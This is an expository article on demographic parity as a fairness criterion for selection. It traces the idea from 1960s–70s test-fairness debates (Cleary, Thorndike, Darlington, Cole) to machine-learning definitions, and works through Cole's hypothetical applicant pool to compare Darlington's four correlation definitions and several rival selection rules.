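# Demographic parity as a fairness criterion, from the testing literature to Dwork et al. 2012

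## What demographic parity requires

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for procedures that select people, for example for college places, jobs, loans or release before trial. A procedure meets it when knowing a person's demographic group does not help predict the decision, which means that the procedure selects the same share of every group. If a college admits 20% of the men who apply, it must also admit 20% of the women. Whether the college meets the criterion does not depend on how well the admitted students later do.

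In 1971 the psychometrician Richard Darlington listed four candidate definitions of a culturally fair test. The last, zero correlation between group and test score, is closely related to demographic parity. Computer scientists introduced equal selection rates to their field around 2009 and, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022), rediscovered the testing literature only later. By then, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2012) had given parity a general definition, while arguing that it was not enough. Darlington's condition and the computer scientists' condition are equivalent for some kinds of data but not for others.

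### The definition

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) compares the testing literature with machine learning, using the same four letters for both. The group variable A is the demographic attribute, such as race or sex. The score R is the number a test or model gives a person, and the decision D is the yes-or-no choice based on that score, with D = 1 for the favourable answer. The outcome Y, which psychometricians call the criterion, is what the score should predict, such as grades or loan repayment. Where the outcome is a number, the institution sets a pass mark and counts anything above it as success.

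A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, P(D = 1 | A = a), where the upright bar reads "given that". Its base rate is the share whose outcome is, or would be, a success. Demographic parity is a statement about selection rates alone:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b), for every pair of groups a and b.

Demographic parity does not depend on the outcome Y. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in their catalogue of definitions, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe it as equal decision rates "regardless of outcome". An auditor can therefore check parity from a list of decisions and group memberships. A bank sees repayment only from the people it lent to, so any criterion that involves Y rests partly on guesses about the people it turned away.

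The definition extends to decisions with more than two possible results, such as credit tiers or triage levels. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, define it as equal rates across groups for each possible result. They also define groups by combinations of attributes, because a procedure can have parity on each attribute separately and still exclude everyone with a particular combination. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply in equal numbers, and a procedure accepts all the Black men and all the white women but nobody else. It selects half of each race and half of each sex, so it has parity by race and by sex, but it rejects every Black woman. A claim of parity therefore means little unless it specifies which groups were compared.

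For a score the corresponding requirement is that R and A be statistically independent. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the user guide of an open-source software library for fairness measurement, spells this out as a condition on every possible cutoff z:

P(R ≥ z | A = a) = P(R ≥ z), for every group a and every z.

If a score is independent of group membership, any decision rule that applies a single cutoff to everybody satisfies demographic parity, wherever the cutoff falls, as Barocas and colleagues note. Using separate cutoffs for separate groups can destroy that parity. It can also produce parity from a score that is far from independent, and an institution with an ordinary test would usually achieve parity this way.

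The criterion is also called statistical parity, group fairness, independence and disparate impact. The last name is confusing because it is also a term of American law.

Three other criteria do involve the outcome. Equalized odds requires equal selection rates across groups among people who would succeed, and equal rates among those who would not. Equal opportunity requires only the first of these. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score or decision succeed equally often whatever their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro named the first two in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and proposed them as replacements for demographic parity. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that equalized odds fits the point of view of the people being judged, since it groups them by what they would do, and that sufficiency fits the point of view of the decision maker, who knows the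 score but not yet the outcome. When base rates differ across groups, demographic parity generally conflicts with both equalized odds and sufficiency.

### A pool of 500 applicants

In *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, Cole compared rival selection rules on a few hypothetical applicant pools. In her Case B, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Scores follow a normal curve in each group, with the same spread but a lower average in the minority group.

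| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 400 |
| Mean score | −1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of score | 1 | 1 |
| Mean outcome | −0.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Base rate (outcome above 0) | 31% | 50% |

These parameters are inferred from Cole's cutoffs and probabilities. In one of her calculations, for instance, a minority cutoff of −0.02 is 0.98 standard deviations above the minority mean, so that mean is −1.

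Both groups share one regression line, Y = 0.5X, where X is the score and Y is the outcome in Cole's notation. The line gives the average outcome for people with a given score, so two applicants with equal scores have equal prospects regardless of group. An applicant who scores 0.71 has an expected outcome of 0.355, but actual outcomes vary around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.87, so the applicant's chance of success is roughly 66%. Cole reports the same 66% for the lowest-scoring applicant admitted under a common cutoff.

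Cole chose a pattern that was common in studies of college admissions at the time. The two groups often had similar regression lines, with lower minority averages on both the test and the grades.

Suppose the college admits the 100 applicants with the highest scores. The cutoff falls at 0.71, and the college selects 4.5% of the minority group (four or five people) and 23.9% of the majority (about 95). With 100 places for 500 applicants, parity would require admitting 20% of each group, or 20 minority and 80 majority applicants. About 31 of the minority applicants and 200 of the majority would succeed if admitted, which is more than twice the number of places, so any rule will turn away people who would have done well.

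Because the number of places is fixed, one group's rate can rise only if the other's falls. Each place that moves from the majority to the minority raises the minority rate by one percentage point and lowers the majority rate by a quarter of a point.

### Measuring the gap

Selection rates are almost never exactly equal in real data, so people who apply the criterion need to measure how far a procedure is from parity. The two usual measures are the difference between the higher and lower selection rates, which is 0 at parity, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher, which is 1 at parity. Under the common cutoff in Cole's pool, the difference is 19.4 percentage points and the ratio is 0.19.

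With three or more groups, Fairlearn's functions compare the highest selection rate with the lowest. In its worked example, three groups have selection rates of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, so the difference is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.67.

Either measure can carry a tolerance, a largest difference or smallest ratio that still counts as close enough; the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines sets the ratio at 0.8. A procedure can pass comfortably on one measure and fail badly on the other. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, derive the exact connection for two groups:

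1 − ratio = difference / larger rate.

In Cole's pool, the ratio of selection rates is 0.194 / 0.239, or 0.81. Because the larger rate is at most 1, the amount by which the ratio falls below 1 is never smaller than the difference between the rates, and it can be much larger when both rates are low. For example, selection rates of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 50% and 51%. But the first pair has a ratio of 0.5, so members of one group are twice as likely to be selected, while the second pair has a ratio of 0.98.

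Yeh and colleagues asked five research teams why their recent fairness papers had used the difference rather than the ratio. All five said they had followed earlier papers. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless there is a reason specific to the application to use the difference.

Comparing groups by the ratio of their selection rates seems right for scarce goods such as college places, but less right elsewhere, because the ratio depends on which of the two decisions one counts. Suppose a court releases 98% of one group before trial and 99% of another. The ratio of release rates is 0.99, which looks like near-perfect parity. But the court detains 2% of the first group and 1% of the second, a ratio of 0.5. The difference is one percentage point whether one counts releases or detentions. Reporting the selection rates avoids having to choose between the ratio and the difference, since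 readers can calculate both.

### Correlation and independence

Two variables are independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. Correlation measures only how closely two variables follow a straight line. It is their covariance (the average of their product minus the product of their averages) divided by the product of their standard deviations, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Independent variables always have zero correlation, but variables with zero correlation can still depend on each other.

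For two groups and a yes-or-no decision the distinction vanishes, and the algebra is short. Let A be 1 for majority applicants and 0 for minority applicants, let p be the majority's share of the pool, and write s₁ and s₀ for the two selection rates. The product AD equals 1 only for a selected majority applicant, so its average is ps₁. The average of A is p, and the average of D is ps₁ + (1 − p)s₀. Hence

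Cov(A, D) = ps₁ − p[ps₁ + (1 − p)s₀] = p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀).

If both groups have members, p(1 − p) is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when the selection rates are equal. Hardt and colleagues write that demographic parity means group membership "should have no correlation with the decision", which is exact for the two-group, yes-or-no case they describe.

Correlation is still a poor measure of a gap's size. In Cole's pool, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.194, or 0.031, and the correlation is 0.194, the same as the gap in selection rates. The two match because the minority's share of the pool happens to equal the share of all applicants selected (20%). If the minority made up only 1% of the pool and both selection rates stayed the same, the correlation would drop to about 0.05, although a minority applicant's chances would be no better.

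The equivalence between zero correlation and demographic parity also fails when there are three groups. If three equally large groups are numbered 0, 1 and 2 and have selection rates of 20%, 50% and 20%, the correlation between group number and decision is zero, because the rise from the first group to the second cancels the fall from the second to the third.

Scores are where the gap between correlation and independence matters most. The same derivation, with mean scores in place of selection rates, gives

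Cov(A, R) = p(1 − p)(mean score of group 1 − mean score of group 0).

So with two groups, zero correlation between group and score means that the groups have the same average score. It puts no condition on the rest of the distribution. Suppose that two groups both have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, and that the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other. The correlation is zero. The selection rates depend on where the cutoff falls:

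| Cutoff | Selected, standard deviation 1 | Selected, standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 75% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 25% |
| 2 | 2% | 9% |

At a cutoff of 1, the more spread-out group is admitted at about one and a half times the rate of the other, and at a cutoff of 2, at four times the rate. This ratio grows with the cutoff, so equal averages do less to produce parity at more selective institutions. At a cutoff of −1, the less spread-out group has the higher admission rate. The rule has parity only when the cutoff is at the shared mean, so parity at one cutoff is no evidence of parity at another.

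Hutchinson and Mitchell accordingly class zero correlation as a relaxation of demographic parity, equivalent to it when group and score have a joint normal distribution. That condition does not literally cover the two-group case, because a variable with only two values cannot have a normal distribution. With two groups, the equivalence holds if the score distributions have the same shape and spread and can differ only in their averages, as in Cole's pool. The correlation between group and score there is about 0.37, and adding one point to every minority score would bring it to zero. This would also make the two score distributions identical, so any common cutoff would select the same share of each group.

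Hutchinson and Mitchell offer a practical reason for settling for the weaker condition. A correlation is a descriptive statistic that anyone can compute from a table of scores with few assumptions, whereas establishing independence requires statistical inference about whole distributions, which can be hard. The drawback for test publishers is that equal averages guarantee equal selection rates only if the distributions also match in other respects. A publisher may not know how many places a college will have to offer, and so cannot know where the cutoff will fall.

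## Zero correlation as a definition of a fair test

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred American employers, and universities that received federal money, from discriminating by race. Many of them selected people with standardized tests, and critics soon asked whether the tests themselves discriminated. An Illinois case had already raised the question. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that in 1964 a state examiner found that the electronics company Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant. The examiner also objected that Motorola's five-minute screening test made no allowance for the disadvantages of "culturally deprived groups". On appeal, the Illinois Supreme Court found that Myart had in fact passed the test, so it never ruled on whether the test was fair.

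The pressure on testers grew over the next few years. According to *Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006), the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took the view in 1966 that discrimination included practices that harmed a protected group, as well as practices intended to harm one. In 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests. Defenders of testing replied that alternatives such as interviews would let in more subjective bias. The two sides had no agreed way to measure bias, and psychologists began to propose formulas.

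### Guion, Cleary and Thorndike

In 1966 Robert Guion, who studied employment tests, defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal probabilities of success in a job unequal probabilities of being hired for it. The definition compares individuals and does not mention groups. It is hard to apply because nobody can observe a person's probability of success. An employer can see which of its past hires succeeded, but it needs a statistical model to estimate a new applicant's probability from those records.

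Suppose a college fits one regression line to all its students and uses it to predict grades from test scores. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called the test biased for a group if the line's predictions for that group's members are consistently too high or too low. Cleary thought "unfair" fit best when the predictions are too low, since the college would then underrate the group.

Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), applied this definition to the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), a college admissions test. Researchers disagreed about whether the SAT predicted anything for Black students at integrated colleges. Clark and Plotkin studied Black students who sought aid to attend such colleges between 1952 and 1956, and reported that SAT scores did not distinguish those who graduated from those who did not. Cleary found this evidence weak for two reasons. Complete records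 existed only for a highly selected group, which tends to hide any relationship between scores and grades. The students had also attended colleges of very different selectivity, so equal grades did not mean equal achievement. Comparing Black and white students within one college avoids the second problem.

Suitable colleges were hard to find because administrators tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and most colleges kept no record of race. At the first of the three colleges that Cleary used, two people independently classified the students by race from identification photographs. Cleary checked their work against a list from the NAACP and found six discrepancies. Cleary then compared the Black students with a random sample of white students and with a second white sample matched on curriculum and class, in case differences in grades came from differences in courses.

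At two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines. At a southwestern college the lines differed, but the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By Cleary's definition, the SAT was slightly biased in their favor there. The samples were small (the second eastern college had 148 Black students among about 10,000), so the study could have missed a modest difference, and Cleary declined to generalize from three colleges.

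Cleary published a journal version in 1968, and others repeated the comparison. Temp's *Test Bias* (1971), another ETS report, compared predictions at 13 integrated institutions, looking particularly for underprediction of Black students' grades. Cole, drawing on these studies, described underprediction of minority grades as very rare. Later work found the same pattern. Camilli cites Young's 2001 review of 49 studies, in which admissions tests overpredicted the first-year grades of most Black and Hispanic students by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale and underpredicted women's by 0.05 to 0.06. By Cleary's definition, then, these studies found a small bias against women.

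That verdict depends on the grades being sound. If instructors mark a group's work unfairly, a test that reproduces the unfairness will pass Cleary's check. Robert Thorndike made this point in 1971, when he noted that the discussion had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" criterion.

Thorndike also thought that a test could pass Cleary's check and still exclude too many members of a group, because two groups may differ much more on the test than in what it predicts. Chung-Yan and Cronshaw, whom Camilli cites, found in 2002 that Black and white people typically differed by one standard deviation on cognitive ability tests used in employment, by about a third of a standard deviation in job performance, and by a tenth when researchers measured performance objectively rather than through ratings. An employer who hires the top scorers on such a test will select fewer Black applicants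 than their likely job performance would suggest.

Thorndike proposed that a selection procedure is fair when each group's selection rate is proportional to the share of that group that would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. The institution may use different cutoffs for different groups to achieve this. Thorndike thought fairness depended on how an institution uses a test, so a judgment about it "must rest on the inferences that are made from the test" and not on a comparison of average scores.

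### Darlington's four equations

Darlington's paper follows Thorndike's in the same 1971 issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. Cleary had defined fairness in terms of regression lines and Thorndike in terms of selection rates, which made their definitions hard to compare. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Darlington put both into a common form by writing fairness as an equation between correlations.

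Darlington called the group variable the culture variable, C, and wrote X for the score and Y for the outcome. With C equal to 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, three correlations matter: r_CX between group and score, r_CY between group and outcome, and r_XY between score and outcome. The last of these measures how well the test predicts. Darlington's four definitions of a fair test give four values for r_CX:

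1. r_CX = r_CY / r_XY
2. r_CX = r_CY
3. r_CX = r_CY × r_XY
4. r_CX = 0

Definition (1) is Darlington's version of Cleary's. To see why, put all three variables on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best straight-line prediction of the outcome is then r_XY times the score, and the error is Y − r_XY X. The covariance of that error with group membership is

r_CY − r_XY r_CX,

which is zero exactly when definition (1) holds. In words, the common line does not on average overpredict for one group and underpredict for the other, so people with equal scores can expect equal outcomes. Hutchinson and Mitchell credit definition (3) with this property, that errors in estimating the outcome from the score are uncorrelated with group, but the algebra assigns it to (1).

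Definition (3) reverses the direction of prediction, estimating the test score from the outcome. The error is then X − r_XY Y, and its covariance with group is r_CX − r_XY r_CY. Setting this covariance to zero gives definition (3), which means that people who go on to do equally well had, on average, equal test scores, whatever their group. Darlington's motive was causal: if ability produces the test score, two groups of equal ability ought to score the same. Hunter and Schmidt objected in 1976 that testers never have ability itself as the outcome, only something like college grades four years later, which cannot cause an entrance score.

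Because the test predicts imperfectly, "equal scores, equal outcomes" and "equal outcomes, equal scores" do not go together. Among people with the same score, those from the lower-scoring group tend to have outcomes nearer their own group's average, unless the gap in scores is larger than the gap in outcomes. Definition (1) requires the gap in scores to be larger, and definition (3) requires it to be smaller.

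Definition (2), which Darlington derived from Thorndike's proposal, lets the groups differ on the test by as much as they differ in the outcome, measuring each difference in standard deviations. Its value for r_CX lies between the values in (1) and (3) and is their geometric mean. Darlington called it a compromise and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

Definition (4) is the zero-correlation criterion. With two groups, it requires equal average scores, regardless of the outcome or the accuracy of the test.

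Darlington illustrated the disagreement with a graph for a fixed r_CY of 0.2. If the test's correlation with the outcome is 0.5, a fair test has a correlation with group of 0.4 under definition (1), 0.2 under (2), 0.1 under (3) and 0 under (4). Definition (1) divides r_CY by the test's correlation with the outcome and (3) multiplies r_CY by it, so both converge on (2) as the test approaches perfect prediction, where that correlation is 1. Definition (4) agrees with the others only when group and outcome are uncorrelated, in which case all four values are zero.

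The graph also shows that the correlation with group that counts as fair rises as a test gets worse at predicting, which is an awkward feature of definition (1). At r_XY = 0.25 it is 0.8, and below r_XY = 0.2 no fair test exists, because r_CX would have to exceed 1. The figures from Chung-Yan and Cronshaw give a concrete example. If two groups differ by one standard deviation on a test and by a third of a standard deviation in job performance, the test satisfies (1) when its correlation with performance within each group is one third. A better predictor with the same gap in scores would not satisfy (1).

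Definition (3) errs in the opposite direction. The value it requires falls to zero as r_XY does, so a score drawn at random satisfies it. Such a score also satisfies (4). Neither definition is therefore a complete account of a good test, although an institution could reasonably require one of them alongside a minimum level of accuracy.

The main advantage of definition (4) over the others is that it leaves out the outcome, so biased grades or supervisors' ratings cannot distort it. Its drawback is that it treats every difference in average scores as unfairness in the test, including differences caused by unequal schooling. The psychologist Anne Anastasi had argued in 1961 that a test score cannot show the origin of the behavior it reflects, and that tests can only show how groups differ "under existing cultural conditions". Removing the difference from the scores does not change those conditions.

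Cleary counted any difference between the groups' regression lines as bias, but definitions based on correlations can also miss a difference in slope. Suppose a pool of applicants is 80% majority and 20% minority, and both groups average 0 on the test and on the outcome. The outcome rises by 0.5 per point of score in the majority and by 0.25 in the minority, and scores have the same spread in each group. Group is then uncorrelated with both score and outcome, so the test satisfies all four definitions. The common regression line has a slope of 0.45. Its errors cancel over the minority group as a whole, but it predicts 0.9 for minority applicants who score 2, when they average 0.5, and −0.9 for those who score −2, when they average −0.5.

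### The four definitions in the pool of 500

In Cole's pool, the minority average is 1 point lower on the score and 0.5 lower on the outcome. For any variable with a standard deviation of 1 within each group and a gap of g between the group averages, the correlation with group in this pool is

0.4g / √(1 + 0.16g²).

Hence r_CX = 0.371 and r_CY = 0.196. The correlation between score and outcome is 0.5 within each group, and the difference between the groups raises it to 0.528 in the pooled data. Since 0.196 / 0.528 = 0.371, the test satisfies definition (1), as it must when both groups share a regression line.

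The college could meet each of the other definitions by adding a constant to every minority applicant's score. Each addition also changes r_XY, so it slightly shifts the values that (1) and (3) require. The table gives all the correlations after each addition, calculated before rounding.

| Points added | Actual r_CX | r_XY | (1) requires | (2) requires | (3) requires | (4) requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
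| 0 | 0.371 | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.196 | 0.104 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.519 | 0.378 | 0.196 | 0.102 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.100 | 0.507 | 0.387 | 0.196 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.400 | 0.196 | 0.096 | 0 |

Without adjustment, the test satisfies only definition (1). Adding half a point to each minority applicant's score makes the gap in scores equal to the gap in outcomes, which satisfies (2). Adding three quarters of a point satisfies (3), because majority applicants whose outcome will be 0 score 0 on average, while minority applicants with the same outcome average −0.75. Adding a full point gives the groups equal average scores, which satisfies (4).

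Each addition makes the test a slightly worse predictor of the outcome across the whole pool. Reaching zero correlation lowers r_XY from 0.528 to 0.490. The ranking of applicants within each group does not change, so the whole loss comes from comparisons between minority and majority applicants. After a full point is added, a minority applicant and a majority applicant with equal adjusted scores differ by 0.5 in expected outcome.

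These additions also show that the correlations only loosely match the selection rules behind them. If the college adds half a point and then admits the top 100 applicants, it admits 10.4% of the minority group and 22.4% of the majority. The minority rate is then 46% of the majority rate, but Thorndike's rule requires 62%, because 31% of the minority and 50% of the majority would succeed. Thorndike's rule and definition (2) coincide in this pool only if the college admits as many people as would succeed.

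Something similar happens with definition (3). Cole remarked that her own proposal, equal selection rates among those who would succeed, satisfies it. But in this pool her rule adds 0.83 points to minority applicants' scores, not the 0.75 that definition (3) requires. Definition (3) compares people with the same outcome, whereas Cole's rule compares everyone above the pass mark. Successful majority applicants exceed that mark by more on average (0.80 against 0.64) and therefore score higher, so successful minority applicants need a slightly larger addition to have the same chance of admission.

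### Darlington's alternative

Darlington listed these four definitions to compare them and then, as Cole reports, rejected them all. Under each one, correlations determine whether a test is fair, with no allowance for anyone's judgment of how much it matters to admit more members of a particular group. Darlington thought this was a policy question that no formula could settle, and urged testers to replace the idea of a "culturally fair" test with that of a "culturally optimum" one.

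The procedure begins with a judgment by the institution. Suppose a college decides that a minority student who achieves an outcome of Y is as desirable as a majority student who achieves Y + k. The college should then look for the test that best predicts

Y − kC,

where C is again 1 for majority applicants and 0 for minority applicants. If the college sees no reason to favor either group, it sets k to zero and is left with ordinary prediction of the outcome. A larger k gives more weight to admitting minority students.

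In the example pool the best prediction of Y − kC from score and group is 0.5X − kC. Dividing by 0.5 gives X − 2kC, and ranking applicants by that quantity is the same as adding 2k points to every minority score. The four definitions therefore correspond to four values of k:

| Definition | Points added | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|
| (1) r_CX = r_CY / r_XY | 0 | 0 |
| (2) r_CX = r_CY | 0.5 | 0.25 |
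| (3) r_CX = r_CY × r_XY | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| (4) r_CX = 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A college that insists on zero correlation in this pool has in effect set k at 0.5, the full average difference in outcomes between the groups. The equation r_CX = 0 does not justify that value, though the college may have good reasons for choosing it. If the difference in outcomes were twice as large and the groups still shared a regression line, the same equation would require a k twice as large, whether or not the college valued minority admissions more.

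The choice of k also changes what counts as an accurate test. When k is 0.5, the original score has a correlation of 0.46 with Y − kC, and adding a point for minority applicants raises the correlation to 0.50. So although the added point made the test worse at predicting grades, it brings the score closer to what the college has said it wants.

Cole objected that the method favors a group from the outset and may neglect the outcome. She argued that when selection takes money and effort, an institution has to weigh the good of admitting more people from a group against the harm of large-scale failure. This is a serious objection to a large k, but it seems weaker as an objection to the method, because a college can lower k if it fears that too many students will fail, and setting k to zero is also a value judgment. Thorndike acknowledged in 1974 that "one's value system is deeply involved"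 in deciding what counts as fair use of a test.

Darlington's method cannot determine which k a college should choose. Two colleges with the same applicants and the same test could set different values of k, and each would have a culturally optimum procedure by its own judgment. The method therefore offered little to anyone who wanted a neutral standard that a court could apply.

### The fourth definition and demographic parity

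By Hutchinson and Mitchell's account, Darlington introduced the "starkly simple" criterion r_CX = 0 in 1971 without dwelling on it, and was one of several writers of the period who defined criteria to explore the possibilities without recommending them. Hutchinson and Mitchell also describe the criterion as "recognizable as modern day demographic parity", which has encouraged the impression that Darlington advocated parity.

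Darlington's equation also differs from demographic parity in that it applies to the score rather than the decision, which depends on the cutoffs as well. Darlington, like Cleary, was asking whether a test was fair, and a test publisher can answer that question before any college has chosen a cutoff.

Later in their paper, Hutchinson and Mitchell correctly class zero correlation as only a relaxation of parity, but they are inconsistent about which of Darlington's definitions matches independence between group and score. In one passage they pair independence with definition (2), r_CX = r_CY, under joint normality. In their summary table they pair it with (4) and list no modern counterpart for (2). The table is right, because r_CX must be zero if group and score are independent, and under definition (2) it is not zero when the groups differ in average outcome. This holds even under joint normality.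 In the example pool, a test that satisfies (2) has a correlation of 0.196 with group, and the minority's average score is half a point lower.

Testers of the time also discussed the share of places each group receives, but under another name. In her 1972 survey of rival ideas of fair selection, Cole listed Darlington's Y − kC as one model and separately listed rules that fix each group's share in advance, which she called the quota model.

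## Proportional selection compared with rival selection rules

Cole's two examples of a quota model were a rule that half of the people selected must be women and a rule that a firm's workforce must contain the same share of minority members as the population. To apply such a rule, the institution sets a separate cutoff for each group and selects the group's highest scorers until it has filled that group's share.

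A group's share of the places is different from its selection rate. If a college with N places reserves a fraction q of them for a group with n applicants, the group's selection rate is qN/n. These rates are equal across groups only when each group's quota matches its share of the applicants. In Cole's pool, where 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, parity therefore requires a minority quota of 20%. If the minority instead makes up 30% of the local population and the college sets its quota to match, it admits 30% of the minority applicants and 17.5% of the majority applicants. If it divides the places equally between the two groups, it admits 50% and 12.5%.

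Demographic parity is thus the version of the quota model in which each group's share of selections matches its share of applicants. Whether this is better than a population quota depends on why people apply. An employer that advertises only in white neighborhoods may receive very few Black applicants, and can still achieve parity by hiring them at the same rate as everyone else. A population quota would expose the shortfall, but it could also oblige an employer to hire nearly everyone who applies from a group with few applicants, including people with little chance of doing the job.

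### The rules applied to one pool

Cole compared five other rules on this pool. The regression rule admits the people with the highest predicted outcomes, which here means the highest scores. Einhorn and Bass's 1971 equal risk rule admits everyone whose chance of success exceeds a minimum. In this pool it gives the same cutoff of 0.71. The other three are Thorndike's rule, Cole's own rule of equal opportunity, and Darlington's method, which produces exact parity when k = 0.5.

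The table also includes the half-and-half quota and a rule that Robert Linn defined in 1973 without recommending it. Under Linn's rule, the people selected from each group must succeed at the same rate.

| Rule | Minority selected | Majority selected | Success rate, selected minority | Success rate, selected majority | Successes per 100 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linn | 3.0% | 24.2% | 76% | 76% | 76.3 |
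| Regression or equal risk | 4.4% | 23.9% | 74% | 76% | 76.3 |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% | 63% | 77% | 75.6 |
| Equal opportunity | 16.4% | 20.9% | 61% | 78% | 75.0 |
| Demographic parity | 20% | 20% | 59% | 78% | 74.3 |
| Half-and-half quota | 50% | 12.5% | 45% | 82% | 63.8 |

The success rates come from integrating the normal distributions in Cole's example. The same calculation gives 4.4% for the minority under the regression rule, compared with 4.5% in Cole's report.

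Linn's rule admits even fewer minority applicants than the regression rule. With a common cutoff, the minority applicants who pass tend to score closer to it than the majority applicants who pass, because fewer of them have very high scores. Their success rate is slightly lower, so the college has to raise their cutoff to remove the difference. Linn's rule admits three minority applicants and equal opportunity admits sixteen, even though both require some rate to be equal across groups.

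Parity reduces the number of successes only slightly in this pool. Moving from the regression rule to parity transfers about 16 places. The minority applicants who gain them score between −0.16 and 0.71, and about 55% would succeed. The majority applicants who lose them score between 0.71 and 0.84, and about 67% would succeed. The success rate on those 16 places therefore falls by 12 or 13 percentage points, a loss of two successes. A lottery among all 500 applicants would produce about 46 successes per 100 places, so parity keeps more than nine tenths of the test's improvement over a lottery. The average outcome among admitted students also falls only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.60, on a scale where the standard deviation within each group is 1.

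The change is larger within the minority group than in the totals. Under the regression rule, the college admits about four minority applicants, of whom three succeed. Under parity, it admits 20, of whom about 12 succeed and eight fail. How bad this is depends on how much students lose by failing. They lose much less if they leave after a free first year than if they leave with large debts.

This small overall loss is specific to the example. Cole also tried pools in which the test predicted outcomes less well for the minority. In two of these, moving from equal risk to equal opportunity lowered the success rate of admitted students from 88% to 81% (Case C) and from 81% to 75% (Case D).

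Equal opportunity can favor the minority more than parity does. In Case C, the two groups have the same average and spread of scores, so a common cutoff produces parity. But that cutoff rejects a larger share of the minority applicants who would succeed, so equal opportunity requires the college to admit a larger share of the minority than of the majority.

### The case for equal opportunity

Cole made the same objection to quotas as to Darlington's method: a college focused on filling its quota may overlook how many of the students will fail. The table supports this objection most strongly for quotas that far exceed a group's share of the applicants. A 20% quota loses two successes per 100 places, while a half-and-half quota loses more than 12, and over half of the minority students admitted under it fail.

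Cole was at least as critical of the regression rule. She thought it served the institution, which wants successful students, at the expense of applicants who could succeed and wanted a fair chance to show it. In the example pool, a minority applicant who would succeed has about a 10% chance of admission under the regression rule, compared with 37% for a majority applicant who would succeed. In the more extreme Case D, about 16% of the minority applicants would succeed, but the regression rule admits none of them.

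Equal opportunity makes the two chances equal, at 32% in the example pool. Cole thought the college, rather than the applicants, should bear the burden of a poor test. Under the regression rule, a group whose outcomes the test predicts badly loses places, because few of its members have high predicted outcomes. Equal opportunity instead requires the college to admit more people from that group until it finds a better test. Cole considered this especially appropriate for public colleges and government agencies, because she thought their interest in successful recruits was a weak reason to deny qualified applicants an equal chance.

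By this standard, parity overcorrects in the example pool. Minority applicants who would succeed have a 38% chance of admission, compared with 31% for majority applicants who would succeed. A majority applicant could complain of losing a place because of group membership, although the gap is much smaller than under the regression rule.

How far equal opportunity is from parity depends on the accuracy of the test. If the test predicts outcomes perfectly in both groups and there are fewer places than applicants who would succeed, everyone the college admits succeeds. The chance of admission for applicants who would succeed is then their group's selection rate divided by its base rate, so equal opportunity is the same as Thorndike's rule, which makes this ratio equal across groups. If the test has no predictive value, applicants who would succeed have the same chance of admission as everyone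 else in their group, so equal opportunity requires equal selection rates, which is parity. A college with a very poor test would therefore end up close to parity even if it cared only about equal opportunity. With the moderately accurate test in Cole's example, the minority selection rate under equal opportunity is 16.4%, between 13.3% under Thorndike's rule and 20% under parity.

Cole acknowledged that equal opportunity also has a weakness. It treats everyone above the pass mark as equally successful, but many institutions care about degrees of success.

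### Three ethical positions

In 1976 the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued that the competing rules reflected three ethical positions, so one could not choose between them on statistical grounds.

An unqualified individualist wants the institution to choose the applicants with the best predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex. A qualified individualist also wants to choose by predicted performance but forbids using race or sex, even when doing so would improve the prediction. A supporter of quotas holds that colleges and large employers have obligations to the whole community, and that each group is entitled to its share of desirable positions.

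In the example pool, where the groups share a regression line, both kinds of individualist choose the common cutoff of 0.71. They disagree in Cole's Case A, which has the same scores but a minority regression line half a point higher, so minority applicants do better than majority applicants with equal scores. An unqualified individualist uses a separate line for each group and admits exactly 20% of each. A qualified individualist who has only the test score must ignore the difference between the lines, and admits 4.4% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority. Ignoring group membership also lowers the expected number of successes, from about 78 to 77.

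In Case A, a person can arrive at parity without believing in quotas. In Case D, unqualified individualism can work just as strongly against a minority, because the separate regression lines lead the college to admit no minority applicants. Whether someone supports using group membership in prediction therefore does not reliably predict whether they will favor equal selection rates.

Quotas can also reduce a minority's share. Cole reversed the two groups in the example pool, giving the 100 minority applicants the higher scores and the 400 majority applicants the lower. The common cutoff falls to 0.10, and the college admits 46% of the minority and about 14% of the majority. A 20% quota would take away more than half of the minority's places. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the college application essay to covert efforts by Ivy League universities to hold down the number of Jewish students,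 who were doing well on the entrance examinations. Anyone who defends parity as a general principle has to either accept it for groups that score above average too or explain why past disadvantage makes a difference, in which case the principle involves more than equal rates.

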